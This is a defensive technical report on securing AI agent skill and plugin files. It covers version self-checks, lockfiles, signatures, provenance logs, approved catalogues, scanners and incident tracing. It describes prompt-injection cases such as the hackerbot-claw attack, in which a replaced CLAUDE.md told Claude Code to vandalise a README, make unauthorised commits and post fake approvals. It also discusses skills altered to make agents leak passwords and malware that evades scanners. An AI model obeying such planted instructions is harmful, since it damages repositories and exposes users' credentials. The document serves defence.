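The rates also need care because the researchers counted a stated intention as success. A separate check confirmed that a command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs, which they attribute mainly to a 120-second limit and restrictions in the test environment. Both agents also had automatic approval for every action, and the prompt told them to review the available skills first. Qwen Code's result was particularly hard to judge. Of the three models that scored the transcripts, one counted 94.8% of its runs as successes and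 another only 22.4%. A comparison with human labels gave 70.9%, which supported the overall estimate.

The study tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, not Claude Code, and its results apply to those models. But in any self-check, an agent can write "I will check the version" and then run out of time before doing it. A user should therefore look for the result of the comparison, preferably with both version numbers.

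### When Claude Code refused a replaced CLAUDE.md

Agents sometimes recognise a bad instruction file. In February 2026, an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw targeted several open-source projects on GitHub. One of them, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to vandalise the README, make unauthorised commits and post a fake approval.

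Cohen (2026) reports in *Hackerbot-Claw* that Claude Code identified the attack within 82 seconds, posted a warning and did not follow the instructions. The attacker tried again 12 minutes later with a subtler version that described the changes as a consistency policy, and Claude Code detected that too. This was the only defence Cohen examined in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution. In the other projects, either the attack succeeded or a person closed the submission.

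This is encouraging, but it is a single case with two attempts, and Cohen's account comes from Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The situation also favoured the defender, because Claude Code was reviewing a stranger's proposed changes, a task that calls for suspicion, and the replaced file was one of those changes. A developer's agent normally loads CLAUDE.md as trusted background for some other job.

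Claude Code also recognised the attack without a version number or a digest, because the instructions were plainly harmful. It would have had much less evidence if the attacker had only deleted a useful rule. A copy of quality-review without the line about passwords looks like a normal skill, and so does Monday's genuine version. An agent can't tell from the text alone whether the line is missing because of an attacker, an old cache or the author's decision.

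The model's good judgement and a check of the file's digest therefore catch different problems. The model may notice a harmful instruction that the approved author wrote, even when the digest matches. A digest comparison can reveal that a sentence is missing when the remaining text gives the model no reason for suspicion. An instruction to verify the file adds little to either safeguard against an attacker, because the attacker controls the file that contains it.

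### What self-checks are good for

The best argument for self-checks is that they catch honest mistakes with little effort. Most outdated skills aren't meant to deceive, and a working check in an old copy will correctly show that the copy is old. Third-party plugins in Claude Code don't update automatically by default, so a reminder inside the skill may be the first sign a user gets that a correction exists.

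The Cursor bug kept plugins on old commits, and the user in *Plugin marketplace sync is stale* compared the plugin with GitHub by hand. A version check inside the plugin could have done this for every affected user. It wouldn't have fixed the bug, but users would have known not to trust Cursor's update button.

A simple check adds little overhead. Reading one label from GitHub takes a moment, and the agent needs to do it only once a day. Checking at the start of every skill uses more tokens and delays the user's work when the connection is slow. A check that only reports is also safer than one that installs, because a mistake in the comparison causes a confusing message instead of a deleted cache.

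Plugin authors can avoid some of these faults by comparing commits as well as labels. The check should cover only commits that change the plugin's folder, or any edit to an unrelated file in the same repository will trigger an alarm. Users who have deliberately pinned an older version should be told that a newer one exists, but not urged to install it.

After a version check, the agent should report "no newer version found" rather than "verified", which suggests that someone has confirmed the file's contents. If the agent can't reach GitHub, it should say that it couldn't check, as ce-update does. To know whether the file is the approved one, a company has to compare it with a record outside the skill, such as a lockfile, using a program that the skill can't change.

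## Checks made outside the file: lockfiles, signatures and approved catalogues

External checks compare a skill with a record kept outside it. The simplest shows only whether the files are the ones somebody approved. Others identify who signed the files, trace them to their source, or limit where users can get them.

### A lockfile for plugins

A lockfile lists the exact versions that a project uses, often with a digest for each. Programmers have used them for years, for example in npm and the Go language. *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes one for agent plugins.

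Under this proposal, a person installs a plugin and reads its files. A tool then computes the SHA-256 digest of every file and writes the digests to seal.json, which the team commits to the project's repository. Before an agent loads the plugin, the host program computes the digests again and compares them with those in seal.json. If any byte has changed, or a file has appeared or disappeared, the program warns the user or refuses to load the plugin. The team needs no keys and no server, and colleagues who use different host programs can share the same seal.json.

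For quality-review, the result depends on which version the team has recorded:

| Copy on the laptop | seal.json lists Monday's file | seal.json lists Thursday's file |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's file | Passes | Fails |
| Thursday's correction | Fails | Passes |
| A fork with an extra rule | Fails | Fails |
| A copy that an attacker has changed | Fails | Fails |

While the lockfile lists Monday's file, the comparison can't distinguish the author's correction from an attack, so somebody has to read the change and decide. Once the team has approved Thursday's file, the comparison also finds stale copies, even though both files are labelled 1.0.0. A lockfile therefore catches stale copies only if someone keeps it up to date.

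Anyone who can change the list in seal.json can approve a malicious plugin, although the change will appear in the project's history. An agent that can edit AGENTS.md can usually edit seal.json too, so the host program should use the last reviewed copy of the list, not the one in the working folder. A stranger's repository may also come with its own seal.json, which can only show that the files match the stranger's list.

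Claude Code adds JavaScript packages to a plugin's cached copy, and Seal would treat those added files as suspicious. A tool could record the digests after the packages are added, but the packages may differ between operating systems. It could also skip the packages, but that would leave them unchecked.

Seal was still mostly a specification when its author described it. A standalone tool was in progress, and the article names Claude Code, OpenCode, Cline and Codex only as programs that could adopt the idea. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a blog article from August 2026, reports that Codex 0.147.0 doesn't recompute the digests of skill files between sessions. It suggests a hook that recomputes them at the start of each session, which is a reasonable stopgap if the hook and its list of digests are stored where the agent can't modify them.

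Some tools for managing skills already have lockfiles. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Workflow Tools* (Kenny, 2026) describes an R package that installs skills from GitHub and tracks their versions in a lock file. The description mentions versions but not digests. A lockfile that stored only the author's version label would miss any change made without updating that label.

### What a signature proves

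A signature can show who made the files, which a lockfile doesn't. The host program normally checks the signature at installation, using a public key it already trusts. That key has to come from outside the skill, or an attacker could supply a new key along with the new files.

Microsoft documents a plugin marketplace where publishers sign each plugin's manifest with Ed25519, a common signing method. The installer checks the signature against a set of trusted keys before writing anything to disk. In any design like this, the signature protects SKILL.md only if the signed manifest includes that file's digest. Otherwise someone could replace SKILL.md without invalidating the signature.

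The signature check misses stale copies because old signatures stay valid. It catches a fork unless the fork's maintainer is also on the company's list of trusted signers, and it catches a substituted copy if the attacker doesn't have the author's key. But if the author makes a harmful edit after the company has approved the skill, the new signature is valid and the company installs the edit.

A signature also doesn't show that a skill behaves as described. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that a signature shows only that somebody endorsed the skill at some point, and that host programs should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code. That seems right, since the malicious xz releases had genuine signatures.

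Companies can get more from signatures by signing skills themselves. A reviewer reads Monday's file and signs it with the company's key, and the company's host programs accept only skills signed with that key. Like a lockfile, the signature records the company's approval of those exact bytes, but it works in every project. However, the company has to protect the key and replace it on every machine if someone steals it.

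Metere's design includes this kind of approval. A signer can attest that a skill's effects stay within a declared list, such as writing to one folder, and the design limits what each signer may attest. The signed manifest also contains a version number that can only increase, which protects against rollback in the same way as TUF's counters.

### Provenance records and public logs

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for provenance records. Each record contains the finished file's digest, the source repository and commit, and the service that built the file. SLSA's levels for builds describe how hard the record is to forge:

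| Build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists, though anyone with access to the build could have written it |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The build service also keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps |

Sigstore is a free service for signing records and files without a long-lived key. If quality-review's author published the skill through an automated workflow on GitHub, signing would go like this:

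1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The workflow signs the provenance record, which includes the skill's digest.
4. Sigstore adds an entry for the signature to a public log.
5. The workflow throws away the secret key, so nobody can steal it later.

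The host program then checks that the digest matches the skill, the signature is valid and the log entry was made during the certificate's short lifetime. It must also check that the signer is the expected one, which is easy to forget. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones could have obtained a valid signature for getpaperclipai. A company can reject that signature only if it has already recorded that Paperclip comes from paperclipai.

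The public log makes misuse easier to discover. Its operator can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without leaving detectable evidence. Quality-review's author could watch the log for releases they didn't make. If a publisher turns out to be malicious, investigators could also look up what else the same identity has signed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ClawHub publisher who put identical malicious content in most of their skills. A log would help in such cases only if somebody checked it, and most hobbyists probably won't watch for signatures in their own name.

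Provenance checks catch forks well because the provenance record names the fork's repository. They also catch files that someone replaced after the build. They fail when an attacker controls the genuine repository or build process, as with the Shai-Hulud variant that produced valid attestations for infected packages. A stale copy also passes unless the company compares the commit in the record with the latest one.

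Since most skills have no build step, a provenance record would only need to tie the folder in the registry to a commit. It is harder to establish how the text got into that commit. SLSA also has levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review each change. These source levels would suit skills better than the build levels.

### Do skill registries sign anything?

There is little sign that skill registries use Sigstore or SLSA. ClawHub had not introduced signing of any kind by 31 May 2026, though it may have done so since. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes how the registry scans each skill before publication, evaluates the results and writes a "skill card" that documents it. The paper lists signing as a fourth step, "proposed, not yet implemented".

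Authors who publish a Claude Code plugin through npm can also attach a provenance attestation based on Sigstore and SLSA. But npm doesn't require one for an ordinary installation, so a company that wanted to rely on attestations would have to verify them separately and reject plugins without them.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

A common package format could have given signatures and digests a standard place. The text of Agent Plugins 1.0, the format that several vendors published in August 2026, does not:

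| Subject | What the specification says |
|---|---|
| Version label | Optional. It recommends semantic versioning (numbers such as 1.2.0), and host programs may use the label to find updates and stale caches |
| Rule that changed files need a new label | None |
| Digest | No field |
| Signature | No field |
| Publisher and source | Optional text fields that host programs don't have to verify |

A program can therefore follow the specification and still miss Thursday's correction because the version label remains 1.0.0. The specification has a stricter rule for its own schemas, which define the manifest's permitted fields. Once its publishers release a schema, they must not reuse its identifier for different contents. Applying the same rule to plugin versions would have solved much of the problem.

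Host programs can't add a standard digest field to the manifest, because it permits only ten top-level fields and programs must report and ignore any others. A vendor may store its own data in a separate "extensions" section, but other vendors' programs will ignore it, so a signature that only Cursor understood would not help someone who installed the plugin in Codex.

The specification also gives each plugin a data folder that the host program must keep across updates. Plugins can use it for downloaded packages and generated code. A check that covers only the plugin's main folder would miss any code in the data folder, and a corrected plugin could keep running code left by an older version. Host programs should check executable files in the data folder too, or delete them at each update and let the plugin recreate them.

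There are reasonable arguments for leaving signatures out of a first version. Vendors already disagree about installation and updates, and requiring signatures could have delayed the format or kept some vendors from adopting it. Five products were compatible at launch, including Cursor and Codex. API Evangelist notes that the project lists signature and provenance verification among its future considerations. An optional digest field in the next version would be a modest first step.

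### Restricting Claude Code to approved catalogues

A company can also limit where plugins come from. In Claude Code, an administrator does this with a list of allowed marketplaces in managed settings, which users and projects can't override. If no list is set, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks every marketplace, including Anthropic's own. Otherwise, users can add only marketplaces that match an entry.

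Claude Code compares most entries exactly, according to Anthropic:

| Entry on the company's list | What the user adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub repository, with no branch | The same repository, with no branch | Allowed |
| A GitHub repository, with no branch | The same repository, with a named branch | Blocked |
| A GitHub repository at the tag v2.0 | The same repository, with no tag | Blocked |
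| A web address | The same address with a slash at the end | Blocked |
| Every repository of one GitHub owner | Any repository of that owner | Allowed from version 2.1.223 |
| Every repository on an internal git server | Any repository on that server | Allowed |

Exact matching sometimes blocks the company's own marketplace because an employee typed its address differently, which is annoying but safe. The broad entries in the last two rows avoid this, but they let anyone who can create a repository under that owner or on that server create an approved marketplace. In a company with thousands of developers, an exact entry seems worth the extra support requests.

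Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and again at every installation, update and refresh, before it contacts the network or reads the files. The check uses the marketplace's address, so it would stop a user from adding a look-alike catalogue with the name of a genuine one. If a user added a marketplace before the company introduced the list and it isn't on the list, Claude Code refuses to install or update plugins from it. Anthropic doesn't say that this removes plugins that are already installed, so an administrator who tightens the list should look for old copies, which may stay in use without receiving further corrections.

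The list covers marketplaces, not the individual plugins inside them. An approved marketplace can point to an outside repository and follow its newest commit, so the outside author can change what employees receive. Employees can install a plugin that runs a command on their machines to produce its files, unless the administrator blocks such plugins with a separate setting. Another setting blocks options that load a plugin for a single session without a marketplace. None of these settings checks an AGENTS.md file that comes with a project, or a skill that a developer copies by hand into a personal folder.

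An approved catalogue works best if its maintainer pins every outside plugin to a commit and employees use a host program that confirms it received that commit. Several host programs failed to confirm this before the Plugin4Shell fixes.

Administrators can also block individual marketplaces, but this is weaker because the company has to know the bad address beforehand, and anyone can publish the same plugin at a new one.

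### Keeping approved plugins on the company's server

A company can also distribute its own copies. Posit Package Manager, which many companies use to supply R and Python packages, has supported agent plugins since release 2026.06.0. Posit's *NEW support for distributing AI Agent Plugins in Package Manager* describes the feature as a way to run an internal repository of approved plugins. According to Posit's *AI Agent Plugins*, the server supplies the plugins through a read-only git address, which users of Claude Code and VS Code add like any other marketplace. Companies need one of Posit's two higher licence levels to use the feature. According to JFrog's *Agent Plugins Repositories*, the company's Artifactory software can also act as a marketplace for Claude Code.

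Such a server works as a private mirror, but it gives little protection if it imports every new commit automatically. The administrator should have someone review changes before the server offers them.

Some package servers also offer dated snapshots. A team can request every package as it stood on 1 September, and every laptop gets the same versions. This prevents mismatched combinations and makes it easier to repeat an old run, but no package is updated until someone changes the date.

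Posit advertises date-based snapshots for R packages, Python packages and editor extensions, but these may not work for agent plugins. Posit's *Installing AI Agent Plugins* gives users an address containing the word "latest", which suggests that they get whatever the server currently offers. Companies that need a fixed set of plugins should test the snapshots before relying on them, or pin the plugins themselves.

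### No changes to a skill while it is in use

An agent may not open a skill's reference files and scripts until hours into a session, so those files can change after all these checks have passed.

Metere proposes that nobody should be able to change a skill during the session that uses it. The host program verifies each skill at startup, before it reads any outside text, and then treats the set of skills as fixed. If the agent tries to edit one, the program stops and asks a person. It logs the attempt, the decision, and the skill's digests before and after the edit. If the person agrees, the edited skill counts as a new one and has to pass verification before the next session.

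Suppose an agent fixes a typo in quality-review. The digest changes, so any earlier approval no longer applies. This holds even for a typo because the host program can't distinguish a corrected typo from a deleted line about passwords without understanding the text. A person can approve the correction in a few seconds.

The rule also addresses deliberate attacks. The blog article on Codex cites a study called SkillHarm, in which attacks that changed a skill after installation succeeded 69.3% of the time. Comparing digests only at installation would miss such a change.

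Verification also affects how often the program interrupts the user. Metere's design has four levels:

| Level | What it takes | Actions that need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, as this is the default | Every action that the program can't undo |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests what it can do | Irreversible actions outside the declared list |
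| Tested | The skill has also passed hostile test runs | The same |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof covers the skill's behaviour | The same |

Metere calls the last level aspirational. The other levels are meant to reduce prompts so that people take the remaining ones more seriously. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on users.

Metere has built much of the design into enclawed, an open-source program from Metere's company. The reported tests cover another part of it, which compares the log of approved actions with what actually changed on disk. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison raised no false alarms and detected every fault the driver program had inserted, though these faults were all of the four types that it catches by definition. In a second test, with attacks written by ten families of language models, the open-source version caught 76.3% and the full version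 80.2%. Metere attributes the misses to attempts that contained no real attack. The paper reports no test of the rule against changing skills during a session.

The comparison also doesn't check the content of what the agent writes. If quality-review has permission to write a review file and copies passwords into it, the log and the disk still match, because the permitted file changed. Metere acknowledges this limit.

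Keeping skills fixed also delays urgent corrections. A session that runs overnight would keep following a dangerous instruction even after the author has corrected it. Metere suggests that a program drop a skill at the next approval check if the company stops trusting its signer, but lists this as an open problem. Meanwhile, companies can limit how long sessions run.

Claude Code administrators can already keep the plugins in the seed directory unchanged throughout a run by setting up the container so that the agent can't write to that directory. This doesn't protect AGENTS.md or skills stored in the project folder.

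### What scanners add

A malicious skill passes all of these checks if the reviewer missed the problem. Scanners that look for suspicious instructions and code could catch some of what reviewers miss, but recent tests give little reason to approve a skill on a scan alone.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports a test of ClawHub's malware detection, Cisco's skill scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. The security company wrote four malicious skills, and every system let at least one through. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and write, and the fourth took a few hours. An attacker can keep adjusting a skill and rerunning a public scanner until the skill passes, so even a good scanner gives limited protection against a patient attacker.

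Trail of Bits published the test on 3 June. According to Unit 42, ClawHub had announced a partnership with NVIDIA to screen skills two days earlier, so the test probably didn't include NVIDIA's scanner. Trail of Bits also contributed improvements to Cisco's scanner. The exact results may therefore be out of date, but the attacker's advantage remains. Trail of Bits advises organisations to use curated catalogues and pins, and it maintains such a catalogue itself.

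Snyk, whose scanner was one of the three on skills.sh, had reported much better results in February. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. Snyk's most serious warnings caught 90–100% of those, depending on the type of warning, and none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh triggered one. But the researchers found the 76 by reviewing skills that their scanner had flagged, so the percentages don't show how many malicious skills it misses.

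Different scanners also flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared three on 67,453 ClawHub skills: VirusTotal (which combines many antivirus engines), a program that searches for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three. Of the skills flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

The differences partly reflect what each scanner looks for. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those and SkillSpector only 14. Among the 25,504 skills rated merely suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 19,209. The automated review used the scanners' results, so its ratings aren't independent evidence. But a registry can't block everything that looks suspicious, because on ClawHub that would remove 38% of the skills.

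False alarms can affect a company's most trusted plugins. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector on the skills installed at a small firm. The scanner rated 15 safe, 23 "caution" and 15 "do not install". Almost all of those rated "do not install" were official vendor plugins, and one was flagged because it contained a warning about malicious instructions. Automatic blocking would have removed tools that staff used every day. The sample was small, and the firm used only SkillSpector's pattern matching, without a language model.

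Churchill advises companies to read a scanner's findings but never block skills automatically, while Snyk's researchers suggest holding skills with the most serious warnings for human review. A company can choose between these policies by running a scanner on skills it already trusts. If few of them trigger a serious warning, holding new skills for review adds little work, but if a quarter do, as at Churchill's firm, staff will soon ignore the warnings.

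VirusTotal has since studied a larger collection of 35,878 submitted skills in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026). As the title indicates, human reviewers can miss things too, which is a good reason to keep using scanners alongside them. Companies should also rescan skills they approved months ago, because a newer scanner may recognise something the old one didn't.

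The table compares the checks in this section. The last three columns show whether each one catches a stale copy, a fork or a substituted copy:

| Check | Reference, and who holds it | When the comparison happens | Stale | Fork | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Digests of approved files, in the team's repository | Before each load | Only after the team records the newer version | Yes, if its files differ | Yes, unless the attacker can edit the list |
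| Author's signature | The author's public key, held by the host program or company | At installation | No | Yes, unless its maintainer is also trusted | Yes, unless the author made the change or the attacker has the key |
| Provenance record and public log | The expected source, held by the company | At installation | Only if the company also checks for the latest commit | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker controls the real source or build |
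| Approved catalogue | Permitted addresses, in the company's managed settings | At installation and update | No | Only if it comes from another catalogue | Only if it comes from another catalogue |
| No changes during a session | The skill as verified at startup, held by the host program | When the agent tries to edit a skill | No | No | Only changes the agent tries to make during the session |
| Content scanner | Suspicious patterns, held by the scanner's maker | Usually at publication or installation | No | Only if something looks harmful | Only if something looks harmful |

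## Tracing which version a run used and withdrawing a bad one

Some bad versions will get past every check. After discovering one, a company has to find out which agents followed it and then remove it from every machine.

A list of installed plugins, the obvious place to start, describes a machine only at the moment someone makes the list. A list made on Friday shows Friday's copy of quality-review, but a review the agent wrote on Wednesday may have used an earlier version, and a session open since Wednesday may still be using that version.

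The list also doesn't show whether the agent read the skill. Host programs load a skill's body only when a task calls for it, so a laptop can have a harmful skill for months without the model seeing more than its description. If the developer saved a personal copy of quality-review, the agent may have followed that copy, which the plugin list doesn't include.

### A bill of materials for each run

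A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for each run of an agent, called a Skill-BOM. The proposal is based on a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers.

The proposal separates three stages. A skill is available if the host program can find it, selectable once the program offers it as a choice (usually by showing the model its description), and active once its instructions are in use. The record would list which skills reached each stage in a run, which ones the program excluded, and the version and source of each.

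This is what the record of one quality-review run might contain, and how much of it Claude Code can supply. Claude Code sends its event log to a server the company chooses, but only after the company sets up the logging.

| Entry | Example | In Claude Code's event log? |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One session on Wednesday | Yes |
| Skill and source | quality-review, from a plugin in the marketplace company-tools | Yes, with detailed logging turned on |
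| Exact version | The commit or digest | No |
| Selectable | The model saw the description at 9:02 | Indirectly, through an event for each enabled plugin at launch |
| Active | The model opened the skill at 10:14 | Yes |
| Permission decisions | The user allowed a test run at 10:15 | Yes |
| Links to other skills | A release skill started quality-review | Partly: the event shows that another skill started it, but not which one |

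A host program could write this record during the run, or a company could assemble it afterwards from its logs. Assembling it later takes less work until there is an incident, but it works only if nobody has deleted the logs and they share identifiers for runs, skills and versions. Xia and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can give false assurance. If the log misses one way of loading a skill, an investigator may clear a machine that used the bad version.

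The full record is still a proposal. In October 2026 the researchers compared eight agent systems, mostly from their documentation. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool could link a skill's use to permission decisions and results, though the first two had to be configured to do so. The other five had gaps. Of the three, only Copilot's tool keeps the text of the skills it loads, so it has the best evidence of which version an agent followed. One researcher did the ratings, so some could be wrong, but it is easy to confirm from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code's log omits skill versions.

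Other parts exist separately. Snowflake's Cortex Agents records which skill the agent selected, with its input and result, and its settings identify the skill's source. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, by Shen and colleagues, presents a design that goes further by checking a skill's content when it loads. According to Xia and colleagues, the design compares the content with the registry's audited record and limits the skill to its approved permissions. A host program that made this comparison could log the result with little extra work.

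A hash doesn't show who approved a version. Xia and colleagues tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, which records a hash of a skill before and after each edit. The agent didn't link those hashes to the proposed change or to its approval. When a proposal rewrote a whole skill, the preview failed, but a valid proposal still took effect once the tester approved it, so an investigator shouldn't assume that whoever approved a bad version had seen it.

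### What Claude Code records when it loads instructions

A company can attach a script to Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded event to log each load of a CLAUDE.md file or a rules file (a smaller instruction file in a project's .claude/rules folder). According to Anthropic, the event fires at the start of a session and again whenever Claude Code loads another of these files, for example when the agent opens a subfolder with its own CLAUDE.md. *HOOKS README*, a third-party summary, lists what the script receives, including the file's path, its type and the reason for loading it, but the list has no digest or version.

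The event doesn't fire when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly, so a company whose projects have only AGENTS.md would get an empty log, and someone might conclude that the agent had no instructions. It does fire if a CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md, so adding a CLAUDE.md that contains only the import line would fix this.

The attached script can compute the file's digest itself, but it runs alongside the session and can't delay the load. If someone edits the file between the load and the script's reading of it, the log will contain the digest of a text the model never received.

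Claude Code logs an event each time the user or the model invokes a skill. The event includes the type of source, such as the user's folder, the project or a plugin. A team could use this to quickly see why a developer with an old personal copy of quality-review gets different reviews from a colleague. However, the event doesn't include the skill's version or digest.

Plugin events include a version label, but it can be misleading. The installation event takes the label from the catalogue entry, while the launch event takes it from plugin.json. If the catalogue has 1.0.1 and plugin.json still has 1.0.0, the log shows two versions for the same files. If the author set no label, neither event has a version, even though Claude Code tracks the commit.

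The launch event also has a plugin_id_hash field. Anthropic computes this hash only from the plugin's name and marketplace, so it stays the same when someone changes the instructions, even though it looks like a digest of the plugin.

By default, the log replaces the names of third-party plugins and users' own skills with placeholders. This protects privacy but prevents investigators from searching for quality-review by name. Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, does the same unless the company captures tool details, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

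A company can add the missing digest with its own hooks, which can also block any skill that nobody has approved. It needs two hooks, because typing a skill's name bypasses the one that runs when the model invokes a skill. Each hook also has to work out which copy of the skill the name refers to. If a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code normally loads the skill anyway. Since version 2.1.295, the company can make it stop instead.

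Claude Code can also log every request it sends to the model, including the instructions in the context. This gives the best evidence of what the model read, but the log contains the whole conversation, with source code and any passwords the agent came across. Claude Code also cuts off each logged request at 60 KB unless the company sets it to write requests to separate files. A digest, by contrast, takes 64 characters and contains none of the project's code.

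The logged text may differ slightly from the skill's file because Claude Code fills in folder paths and can run commands that add current information. The logged text's digest would then match no published version, so the log should include the digest of the original file.

### A bad version on 50 machines

Suppose a company has quality-review installed on 50 machines. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, an attacker with access to the author's account adds a sentence that makes the agent copy passwords into its reviews. The author removes it at 9:00 on Thursday. The version label stays at 1.0.0 throughout, but the host program updates by commit, so the unchanged label doesn't prevent updates. The program checks for a new commit at each launch, and each session keeps the version it started with.

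The numbers are invented:

| Machines | What happened | Did the agent read the bad instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Started no session during the two days | No |
| 5 | Started a session and used the skill, but the update had failed, so they still had the good version | No |
| 12 | Started a session with the bad version but never used the skill | No |
| 15 | Started a session with the bad version and used the skill before Thursday's fix | Yes |
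| 3 | Got the bad version on Wednesday, failed to download the fix, and first used the skill in a new session on Friday | Yes |

If the log contains only names, labels and times, every entry shows 1.0.0. The investigator can still look for sessions that started during the two days and used the skill, but dates identify the version only if every update works. Here the search finds 20 machines, five of which had the good version, and misses the three that used the bad version on Friday.

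Now suppose the host program also logs the skill's digest at launch and at each use:

| Question | Names, labels and times | With digests |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines started a session with the bad version? | 35 candidates, 5 of them wrong | 30 |
| Which agents read the bad instructions? | 20 candidates, 5 of them wrong, and 3 machines missed | 18 |
| Did anyone use the bad version after the fix? | Can't tell | Yes, 3 machines |
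| Did any machine have a version that nobody recognises? | Can't tell | No, because every digest matches a known version |
| Did a password end up in a review? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The five false alarms waste some of the company's time. The three missed machines are more serious, because their reviews may contain passwords that nobody knows to replace. Digests narrow the search to the right 18 machines, but someone still has to read their reviews.

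The digest has to cover the skill's whole folder. The Paperclip clones kept their harmful directions in a separate setup guide, so a digest of SKILL.md alone wouldn't have changed. Investigators also need to know whether the agent opened the guide. With detailed logging on, Claude Code records the path of each file the agent reads with its file-reading tool.

A digest identifies a text only if somebody has kept a copy of the text. Claude Code deletes the old version's folder about 14 days after a machine updates. Uninstalling a plugin can also delete its data folder, which may contain code that the plugin downloaded. Companies should therefore copy both folders before they clean up a machine.

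Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days unless the company using it changes the setting. In an attack like event-stream, which went unreported for 78 days, the earliest transcripts would be gone before the report. A record of skill names, times and digests is small enough to keep for years, and should be stored on a separate server where malware on the laptop can't edit it.

### When a marketplace withdraws a plugin

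Publishing a clean version is usually the quickest way to replace a bad one, because users receive it as an ordinary update. If the author has disappeared or is the attacker, the marketplace may have to withdraw the plugin instead.

According to Anthropic, the maintainer of a Claude Code plugin catalogue withdraws a plugin by deleting its entry and recording its name as removed. After a user's catalogue refreshes, Claude Code takes the plugin out of the user's settings the next time it starts and shows a notice that the marketplace removed it. If the maintainer doesn't record the removal, the user sees an error that the plugin can't be found. Versions before 2.1.193 show that error even when the removal was recorded.

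The record can't include a reason for the withdrawal, so a user who sees the notice can't tell whether the author retired the plugin or someone found malware in it. The user may well install a fork to get it back.

The removal doesn't reach every copy:

| Copy | What happens after the removal |
|---|---|
| Plugin in a user's or project's settings | Claude Code drops it at the next launch, once the catalogue has refreshed |
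| Plugin in a company's managed settings | Claude Code can't edit these settings, so an administrator has to remove it |
| Plugin in a container image | It stays until someone builds a new image |
| Plugin in an open session | It probably stays in use until the user reloads or ends the session |
| Fork, private mirror or entry in another marketplace | Nothing |

Third-party catalogues don't refresh automatically by default, so a withdrawal can take as long to arrive as a correction. Skills with hooks pose an extra risk in open sessions, because once a user or the model has invoked one, Claude Code normally keeps running its hooks for the rest of the session.

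Claude Code may also be able to uninstall withdrawn plugins automatically. According to an unofficial copy of its code, *source dump of claude code*, it keeps a list of plugins it removed because their marketplace had delisted them, and shows them as "Flagged" until the user dismisses them. The marketplace has to opt in, but Anthropic's list of catalogue fields doesn't include such an option. Relying on this feature is risky for companies until Anthropic documents it.

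Blocking the whole marketplace during an incident would stop machines with the bad version from getting the corrected one. Removing the marketplace from a machine's settings is more thorough, because Claude Code then uninstalls every plugin that came from it. The user also loses the harmless ones, which is acceptable for a few days.

Forks and mirrors have to be removed separately, as TrojanPony's surviving forks showed. A company with a private mirror has to delete its own copy, and the marketplace cannot know that the mirror exists. Anyone can also use digests to search for exact copies of the bad files, but the search would miss a fork with one changed word.

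### Should registries be able to disable installed copies?

A skill registry can stop offering a skill, but there is no public sign that ClawHub or skills.sh can disable copies already on users' machines. ClawHub can stop new downloads by itself, but a skill delisted from skills.sh stays available until its GitHub repository is also removed. After the Paperclip clones were taken down, users still had to find and delete the skills they had installed.

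Claude Code's removal record comes closest to remote disabling, since any marketplace maintainer can use it to turn off a plugin on machines that refresh the catalogue. It applies to a plugin's name, so it can't turn off only the bad version.

The main argument for remote disabling is speed. Most users of a malicious skill will never read a security company's report about it, so warnings alone would leave many copies in use, and each day of delay gives the skill another chance to run.

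The main argument against it is that a mistake would reach everyone at once. If a registry had acted on the scanner ratings at Churchill's firm, staff would have lost official plugins they relied on. An attacker who took over the registry could also disable skills that protect users. An agent without quality-review can still review code, but it no longer has the line about passwords, and people may not notice.

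Remote disabling adds little to a marketplace's power over users with automatic updates, because the marketplace can already send them new instructions at any time, which is more dangerous than turning a skill off. Remote disabling would matter more to companies that pin their plugins, because they do so to stop outsiders from changing what their agents do.

On balance, registries should be able to disable installed copies of confirmed malware, within tight limits. A registry could publish a signed list of bad digests, and host programs could download the whole list and compare it with their own files, so the registry wouldn't learn what anyone had installed. Listing digests would also avoid disabling good versions that share a label with the bad one. The note-taking program Obsidian already has a similar list, which can disable particular versions of a plugin on users' devices.

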